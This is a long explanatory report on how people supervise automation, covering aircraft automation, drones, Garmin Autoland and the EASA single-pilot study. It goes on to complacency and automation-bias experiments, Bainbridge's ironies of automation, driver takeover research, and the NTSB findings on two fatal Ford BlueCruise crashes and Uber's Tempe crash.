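Software can cause an emergency. PARC/CAST describes a 2005 case in which software on a Malaysian Boeing 777 let false readings from a sensor with a known fault reach the flight computer and the autopilot. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, so the crew had to work out what to do.

Sarter and colleagues chose accidents that pilots had kept from becoming worse, so these cases show what good crews can do but not how often crews do it. Their report also mentions TransAsia flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine failed and the captain shut down the working one. In other cases the pilots and the automation both helped. After birds disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, envelope protection helped keep the aircraft from stalling, and everyone survived.

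### Aircraft with nobody on board

Military drones have flown millions of hours with no one on board. The Washington Post's 2014 investigation of American drone crashes used the US Air Force's count of Class A mishaps, the most serious category, which covers deaths, permanent disability and very costly damage. The Predator had about 14 of these per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years, but fewer than five from 2009. The larger Reaper had about three from 2009, compared with about two for the crewed F-16 fighter and about 1.5 for the crewed F-15.

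The Predator's improvement shows that experience made a large difference, but even the Reaper had somewhat more mishaps per hour than the fighters. The gap would be much wider per flight. With hypothetical flights of 15 hours for a Reaper and an hour and a half for an F-16, the Reaper would have about 15 times as many mishaps per flight.

The drones' missions should have been easier, since drones spend most of their time circling at a steady height, whereas fighters practise combat. But the Predator had one engine and few backup systems, and its crew could lose control of it if the satellite link broke. It also cost a small fraction of what a fighter did and carried no pilot, so the Air Force had less reason to pay for extra safety.

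An aircraft's mission affects its accident rate far more than whether the pilot is on board. Boeing reported six airliners lost in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, or about 0.008 per 100,000 hours. Fighters and drones both have serious mishaps at hundreds of times that rate, although the military count includes expensive damage that doesn't destroy the aircraft.

Drones also don't show how a machine performs alone, because pilots on the ground flew the Predator and the Reaper. These pilots had a narrow camera view and none of the sensations of flight, and they usually landed the aircraft by hand. Their mistakes caused some of the crashes.

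Pilotless passenger flight has barely begun. In March 2025 China's aviation regulator gave two companies permission to carry paying passengers in the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot, made by the Chinese company EHang. Staff on the ground monitor its short flights. Services like this are far too new and small for their accident rate to be compared with an airliner's.

### An automatic landing when the pilot can't fly

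Garmin's Emergency Autoland is the clearest case of a machine that can finish a flight without a pilot. The Air Current traces the idea to a Learjet accident in which the cabin lost pressure and the pilots passed out. RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real-World Emergency Landing After In-Flight Crisis* reports that around 1,700 small private and business aircraft have the system.

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a button. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways it can also start automatically. If it detects erratic flying, it steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. It makes the same check if a separate emergency mode has already brought the aircraft down to a lower altitude. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over.

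Autoland then sends the emergency transponder code and broadcasts a Mayday call on the pilot's last frequency and the international emergency frequency. It waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft, then broadcasts its position, which runway it will use and when it will land. According to the business aviation association NBAA, it picks the most suitable nearby airport, avoids high ground and bad weather on the way, and lands. In a demonstration, the association's president pressed the button at 10,000 feet, and the aircraft landed and stopped on the runway centreline.

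Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that a Beechcraft King Air with no passengers had a pressurisation problem after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and that the system activated automatically. The aircraft landed near Denver, and nobody was hurt. The system had sent controllers a message that the pilot was incapacitated, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the pilots were conscious and chose to leave Autoland on as a precaution.

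One success can't establish how reliable Autoland is, since even a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. But Autoland doesn't need to fly as well as a healthy pilot to save lives, because the alternative is often a passenger who has never landed an aircraft, or nobody.

### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have a more modest proposal for airliners, in which one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept. They argue that cockpits already have enough automation for this, and it would let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required the arrangement to be at least as safe overall as flying with two pilots.

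Dutch and German aerospace centres tested the idea for the agency. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a large survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The sleeping pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. EASA's guidance already lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control.

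When a problem in the simulator interrupted one pilot's rest, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the woken pilot had missed so much. Most participants also had trouble following the rule that this pilot should recover before helping. Some thought the rule was unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one sleeping. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one.

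Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would help the two pilots brief each other, so nobody could estimate how well the systems would work. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the study concluded it could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two in current cockpits. This does not prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous, so the headline of AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) goes too far.

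EASA paused its work on new rules for single-pilot operations. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Airbus is expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025).

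Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) had argued before the study ended that safety tends to suffer when economic gains come first. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots were more measured, calling the study "not a final verdict". The unions have jobs to protect, as manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but independent research supports their safety case. Sarter and colleagues found that a second pilot shares the work in an emergency, watches the instruments and can take over if the first falls ill.

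### Which comparisons the flight record can answer

The aviation record comes closest of the three human-machine comparisons to showing whether people with automation do better than people alone. It compares crews with more automation to crews with less, and the fall in loss-of-control accidents is good evidence that the additional automation has helped.

There are no pilotless airliners, so no airline safety record shows how a machine alone compares with pilots alone, or with pilots and machine together. Even EASA's study, which compared two pilots with one, kept a human at the controls in both cases.

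The world's jets had 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025. Pilotless airliners would need to make about 33 million flights without a fatal accident, nearly as many as the world's jet airliners make in a year, to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. The 33 million figure comes from the same reasoning that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars.

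## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

Airline crews and drivers of Level 2 cars have to watch for failures that may not come for months. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people, including pilots, do this poorly when they have other work to do. Researchers disagree about how much of the neglect is a mistake, since constantly checking a very reliable machine can waste effort.

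### Watching while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of the problem. Its 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

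The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with a changing one. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because some of the constant routines had low reliability. Repeated changes seem to have kept people checking, whereas they became less watchful when the routine's reliability stayed the same.

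When participants only had to monitor, they were very good at detecting failures, however reliable the automated routine was, so boredom alone doesn't explain the result. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and people who only have to watch might still lose concentration on a long drive or flight.

### Missed events and false advice

To tell whether a machine makes people less watchful, researchers need to see how well people do the same task without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such a comparison with 80 students. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

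Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly. The unaided score for the six events with false instructions is derived from the other scores by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
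| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, such as missing an unannounced event, and commission errors, such as following a false instruction. The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided students, and nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six false instructions.

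They still did better overall, because the aid helped them on about 11 events and hurt them on about 6. If the 12 events it got wrong had each mattered twice as much as the others, the students would have done better without it. That could easily happen on the road, where glare or fog may block the view of a car's cameras just when a mistake is most likely to cause a crash.

The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

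Professional pilots make these errors too. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though researchers had reminded them of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on simulated flights in which the automation failed or misled pilots of airliners with electronic displays. When explaining their decisions, the pilots often "remembered" supporting signs that had never appeared, so some may have believed that they had checked.

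Acting on a fire warning may be a sensible policy even if some warnings are false, because an airliner can usually fly safely with one engine shut down, while an uncontrolled fire can destroy it. But the pilots could have compared the warning with the engine's other instruments in moments.

### Complacency as a problem of attention

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do gives less attention to the one the machine is handling. If the machine misses a fault, that person probably will too. If the machine gives false advice, they may follow it without looking at the other evidence, or may look at the right instrument without taking in the reading. As long as the machine works, neglecting it has no bad consequences, so nothing discourages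 the habit.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency. They found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

Reports from real flights fit this explanation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff had reported to a confidential American database. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. The analysis suggests why pilots fail to monitor, but it can't measure how often they do, because people choose what to report.

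If divided attention is the cause, a second person helps only if they have attention to spare. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair had to help monitor while doing multiplication problems, much as a co-pilot might be busy with the radio.

The same experiment tested different instructions to the students. Telling them they must verify the aid's directions made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six false directions, compared with 3.8 after the standard training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. This makes sense, because even someone who has decided to question the aid's advice can't respond to an event they haven't noticed.

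Extra motivation has done little to reduce overreliance. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, those pilots did not do significantly better than the others. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, although they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Questionnaires meant to identify complacent people have given contradictory results. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment with 40 students in which high scorers on a complacency scale did worse at both monitoring and steering, but Lee and See cited the opposite result. An airline that used the scale to choose pilots could therefore reject the ones who monitor best.

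People don't always use automation when they can. Gawron also describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let an unreliable computer sort letters from numbers. Only 35% of students used it in normal conditions, and 50% used it when they were busy. When Riley tested pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

### When checking less is rational

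Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even someone who checks as often as the risk justifies will miss some failures between checks. To judge whether someone was complacent, a researcher must know how often they checked and how often they should have, and a count of detected failures shows neither.

Suppose a fault does its harm gradually, like a slow fuel leak. Faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, each causes a loss of *k* for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check takes attention worth *c*. Someone who checks every *T* hours will discover a fault *T*/2 hours late on average, so the total loss per hour is *c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*k*)). If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks is ten times as long, so a pilot is right to check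 a dependable fuel system less often than an unreliable one.

A driver may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash after the automation fails, so an occasional glance at the road gives little protection. Suppose a car travelling at 60 mph makes an error that the driver must correct once every 50,000 miles, or about every 833 hours. If every uncorrected error caused a crash costing $50,000, watching the road would be worth $60 an hour, which is more than most people would pay to read their email. If the errors came once every 5 million miles, watching would be worth only 60 cents an hour. Looking away might then be a defensible risk for the driver, but it would also endanger other people on the road, such as cyclists.

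*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes the missing standard, a model that calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and how much worse any other pattern would be. In this simulation, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was consistently and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than others, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse, so they may instead have started with a bad strategy and slowly corrected it.

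Skitka's results are harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The aided students thought the aid missed almost one event in five, which was a good reason to keep checking the gauges. They also steered no better than the unaided students and reported just as much effort, so any attention they saved had no measurable benefit. Still, the students were earning course credit and risked nothing by missing a gauge. A more decisive experiment would record where people looked, make failures have consequences for them, and compare their checks with a calculated optimum.

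### Why experience teaches so little

Even a driver who wants to check the right amount has to know how often the car fails, and she can learn that only very slowly from her own driving. Suppose again that the car needs her to intervene once every 50,000 miles on average, and that she drives 12,000 miles a year. If failures occur independently, she should expect 0.24 a year, and her chance of seeing none in a year is e^−0.24, or about 79%.

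For comparison, the human drivers in the IIHS study of Waymo had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one in about 246,000 miles. If a car failed that often, its owner would have a 95% chance of a year without a failure. So a car would seem flawless to most owners in their first year whether it failed as often as people crash or about five times as often.

The table shows how little people can learn from a perfect record. The last column is for an owner who starts out thinking she is equally likely to have the worse car or the one that matches human drivers.

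| Years without a failure | Chance with a failure every 50,000 miles | Chance with a failure every 246,000 miles | How sure she should be that she has the better car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 49% | 86% | 64% |
| 5 | 30% | 78% | 72% |
| 10 | 9% | 61% | 87% |

After a year without a failure, a driver should be only slightly more confident in her car than when she started. She would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a failure, which would take 61 years, to show with 95% confidence that the car was at least as good as human drivers. This follows from the same reasoning that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars. Even if unreported crashes make the true human crash rate twice the reported one, the worse car still fails more than twice as often as people crash.

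Real experience is even less informative than in this calculation, because failures are not independent. They tend to happen in particular places, such as a confusing junction or a stretch of roadworks. After ten thousand perfect miles on the same commute, an owner still knows little about how the car will handle an unfamiliar road. A software update may also change how the car behaves, which makes earlier experience less relevant.

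About one owner in five would experience a failure in the first year. Some of them might give up on the system after that one failure, even though their cars were as reliable as everyone else's. Owners would then disagree about the system's reliability because of luck. Carmakers can combine records from millions of cars and learn the failure rate long before any owner does.

### Bainbridge's ironies

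Someone overseeing an automated machine has to check it for failures and deal with any they find. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make both jobs harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. But people can watch effectively for a rare event for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

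Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. The machine keeps correcting for it, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. The operator then takes over a system that is already close to its limits.

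An operator who has to take over may also be poorly prepared. Manual skills fade without use, as some pilots' flying skills have. People recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A driver who suddenly has to take over from a car has no such time to prepare.

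Her best-known conclusion from this was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

This argument rests mainly on reasoning, supported by studies of skill and attention, and some steps are stronger than others. People lose practice with almost any system that rarely needs their help. The claim that people can't judge a better decision-maker is less general, because it is often easier to recognise a bad outcome than to produce a good one. For example, a passenger who couldn't design steering software can still see that the car is heading for a wall.

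### Better routine work, worse recovery

Bainbridge's argument implies that adding automation should improve ordinary performance but make breakdowns harder to handle. This prediction is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues supported it with a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA means degree of automation.

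Within each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked systems as more automated if they did more of a given task or went further through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
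|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was happening | −0.29 |

Automation's benefit to routine work is better established than its harm to recovery. Sixteen experiments measured routine performance, but only nine measured recovery. Five of those nine found worse recovery with more automation, three found essentially no relationship, and one found better recovery.

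The harm seemed greatest when machines went from analysing information to choosing what to do, where the correlation with recovery reached −0.90. This would matter more for autopilots and partial automation in cars, which choose actions and carry them out, than for a collision warning. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both by the same three researchers, because the others in that comparison did not measure recovery. Most of the 18 experiments also used students doing simplified tasks.

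*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews used a computerised procedure system that did varying amounts of their work. More automation did not harm their response to failures or reduce their workload, and their awareness of the situation increased.

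Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure system itself had never failed. The crews had dealt with a broken valve in the plant while the automation kept working, and good automation might help with that. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and its awareness test covered which readings were important but not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The crews did rate themselves as more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

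The objection about the procedure system is convincing. The experiment provides good evidence that automation can help skilled crews through a fault in the equipment they control, but little evidence about what happens when the automation breaks down. But Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether their result holds in complex real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers should not expect simple experiments to predict how people will cope with complex technology.

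Newer research on cars has not settled the question. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances as mixed. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) looks at a related decision, when drivers switch automation on or off. Its 16 participants, aged 19 to 31, drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with roadworks and rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident at intersections.

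In their model, a driver's trust one second from now depends on current trust and on whether the car is in roadworks. The equation is *T*(next) = *aT*(now) + *bd* + *c*, where *d* is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to each driver. Perceived risk and workload follow similar equations. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is heavy enough. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both determined the choice. Workload mattered for only one participant.

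The model fitted several drivers well, but Jeevanandam and Jain tested it on the same drives they had used to build it, so it might predict new drives less accurately. The simulated car also never made a mistake, so the experiment could show when people chose to rely on it, but not whether they would have noticed a failure.

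## How do drivers behave when the car does most of the driving?

When a car steers and controls its own speed, drivers tend to look at the road less, and some respond too late or not at all when the car fails to detect a hazard. Overconfidence explains part of this. But people also drive ordinary cars while bored, distracted or drunk, so a crash with the automation on doesn't prove that the driver trusted it too much.

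### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Drivers can fail to act even while looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers on a track in cars that needed supervision but drove very reliably. After half an hour, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Across two of the three experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

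*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the test those 76 drivers took in more detail. They sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a track near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Their car followed another at up to 70 km/h. As their car came over a crest, they could briefly see the obstacle about 11 seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again. When the lead car swerved away, they were about 60 metres from the obstacle and had three seconds to brake or steer. Their own car did not brake, steer away or warn them.

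The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the system had limits, such as with objects in the lane, and that the driver must step in. During the drive, they also sent reminders to anyone who looked away too long or too often, and these kept people's eyes on the road. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the rest.

Drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to do anything, or had realised too late. Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. This points to a mistaken expectation more than a failure to see the obstacle, since the drivers had the information but seem to have assumed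 that the car had it too.

Inattention probably still played a part. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour. They may have been looking at the obstacle when they hit it without having followed the traffic before the crash.

The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just failed to brake might well explain it by saying they trusted the car. Körber, Baseler and Bengler provide better evidence that trust itself slows people down. They changed drivers' trust before the drive, and the high-trust group took control later and had more collisions.

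Driving on a track may also have encouraged trust. Two members of the research team sat in the back seat, so participants could reasonably have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. Some drivers may also have chosen to run over the rubbish bag, although people hit the stationary car about as often. All 76 drivers used the automation, so nobody knows how many would have hit the obstacle while driving by hand.

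### How long a takeover takes

Most experiments on takeovers involve Level 3 systems. Researchers usually measure the time from the car's request to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds.

Takeover times vary so widely partly because the experiments gave drivers very different reasons to hurry. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people in a simulator took control when they felt ready, with no hazard ahead, and needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. People act much faster when they can see that they are about to hit something, but they can take over badly when they rush. In one simulator experiment, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether they had five or seven seconds' warning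 of an obstacle, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

The simulated Level 3 car in *Highly automated driving* gave drivers eight seconds to regain control. At 70 mph a car covers about 250 metres in that time, so its sensors must recognise a problem from a long way off. Eight seconds is much longer than the average of 2.7, but a carmaker has to allow for its slowest customers, including those who were reading when the alarm sounded.

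These times make Level 2 look safer than it is, because a Level 2 driver may get no request to take over and must first realise that the car is not responding. On the Gothenburg track, three seconds was enough for most drivers, but some had not started to respond by the time they hit the obstacle.

### Where drivers look

Automation can change where people look even when they have nothing else to do. For *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator built around a Peugeot 308. The car switched between manual and automated driving as it passed through countryside, suburbs, roadworks and traffic jams. A tablet beside the driver showed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and whether automation was available.

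With the automation on, the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was about 1.6 times what it was in manual driving, and the share spent looking at the speedometer was about a third of what it was. The share spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly. This is surprising because, in an earlier study cited by Cai and colleagues, drivers looked towards the road 75.4% of the time in manual driving and only 41.2% with the automation on.

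The results probably differ because participants in the earlier study had other tasks to do during the automated stretches, while those in the 2026 experiment had none. If so, automation mainly lets drivers look at something more interesting, rather than making them look away from the road, and on a real journey they nearly always have a phone. The 2026 participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and were frequently asked to take over, both of which would tend to keep them alert.

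### Getting used to it on ordinary roads

Owners have months to develop habits, but a simulator session lasts only an hour or two, so researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month each and filmed them driving. Ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control. The other ten had a Volvo with both adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane steering and makes the car Level 2. The researchers looked for signs that drivers had disengaged, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

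At first the automation made little difference. After a month, the drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove the same car manually.

IIHS and MIT later studied 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, using Autopilot for the first time. They covered just over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the last, the number of warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by 64% as drivers learned to respond sooner. They weren't necessarily watching the road more, since a quick nudge of the wheel was usually enough to stop the warning.

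These samples are small, and the volunteers knew that cameras were recording them, which probably made them behave better than usual. On the other hand, drivers tend to switch the system on where driving is easy, so some of the extra glances away might have happened without it. But that can't easily explain why drivers became more disengaged over the month, unless they also started driving on easier roads.

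The 2023 interviews with 103 Tesla users by Nordhoff and colleagues, which Mukherjee and colleagues summarise, help explain how such habits form. Drivers said the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around. Nordhoff and colleagues thought drivers intervened late partly because they couldn't see how the car reached its decisions. A driver who can't tell whether the car has noticed a cyclist has to either intervene early every time or wait to see whether the car responds.

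Some Tesla users, by contrast, describe losing trust in the system. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car braked for no reason, dropping from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly. The driver didn't use the system for about a month afterward. Others complained that the car told them to put their hands on the wheel when they already were.

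Drivers who learn from false braking that the car brakes too readily could wrongly become even more confident that it will brake for a real obstacle. This could happen even though every driver notices these failures, which should lower trust.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), draws on data from the cars.

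| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in roadworks) |
| Obstacle | Honda stopped in the centre lane | Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane |
| People killed | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
| Last recorded alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
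| Where the driver's eyes pointed in the last 5 seconds | Mostly at the central screen | At the windscreen throughout |
| The monitoring system's verdict | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or swerving by driver or car | None | None |

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been visible to him for about 12 seconds. A woman ahead of him, who was driving manually, changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford alerted its driver to look at the road eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was less than 900 feet away. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road for no more than about a second in total, and his final glance at it lasted 0.2 seconds.

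The monitoring system gave no alert in those five seconds because it warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without a warning.

The car failed to brake partly because of a design decision. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control did not respond to any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. Automatic emergency braking remained on at that speed, but it worked only if the camera and radar agreed with high confidence. Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect braking systems of that generation to meet that condition for a stationary car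 at night at motorway speed.

The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. So even an owner who had read the manual carefully could have believed the car would slow down for a stopped vehicle, especially if it had done so at lower speeds.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the centre lane also contributed. The Honda may have been there because of its driver's condition, as his blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes intoxication.

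In Philadelphia, the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's sensors tracked that car as it moved aside but didn't register the Hyundai until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. The Ford requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The monitoring camera recorded the Ford's driver as looking ahead throughout the final five seconds. But an image from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, above the steering wheel. NTSB found that the system couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at something held up in the same line of sight. Phone records ruled out a call or text at that moment, but investigators never had access to the phone, so they couldn't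 check whether she was using it for something else.

She had also been drinking. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a test found the active ingredient of cannabis. At 71 mph she would have had a clear view of the Hyundai for at most about five seconds, possibly less because of the car in front, compared with nearly eight seconds at the 45 mph speed limit.

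The probable cause was impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction that stemmed from overreliance and misuse. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's design, which allowed hands-free driving at 27 mph over the limit in roadworks. An optional feature adjusted the car's speed to the limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

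### A paid safety driver in Tempe

The drivers of both Fords were private motorists, but employing someone to watch the road doesn't solve the problem either. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. It hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that the safety driver had been watching television on her phone.

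The car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Once it determined that a collision was imminent, its software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms, and had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. The safety driver looked up about a second before impact and braked only after it.

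The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. She was paid to watch and knew that the car was experimental, so misleading advertising can't explain her behaviour. Long stretches of uneventful driving may have persuaded her that the car would drive safely without her attention. But she may equally have been bored and given little thought to whether it would, and Uber had designed a job in which nobody would notice that she wasn't watching.

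### How much of this is overconfidence?

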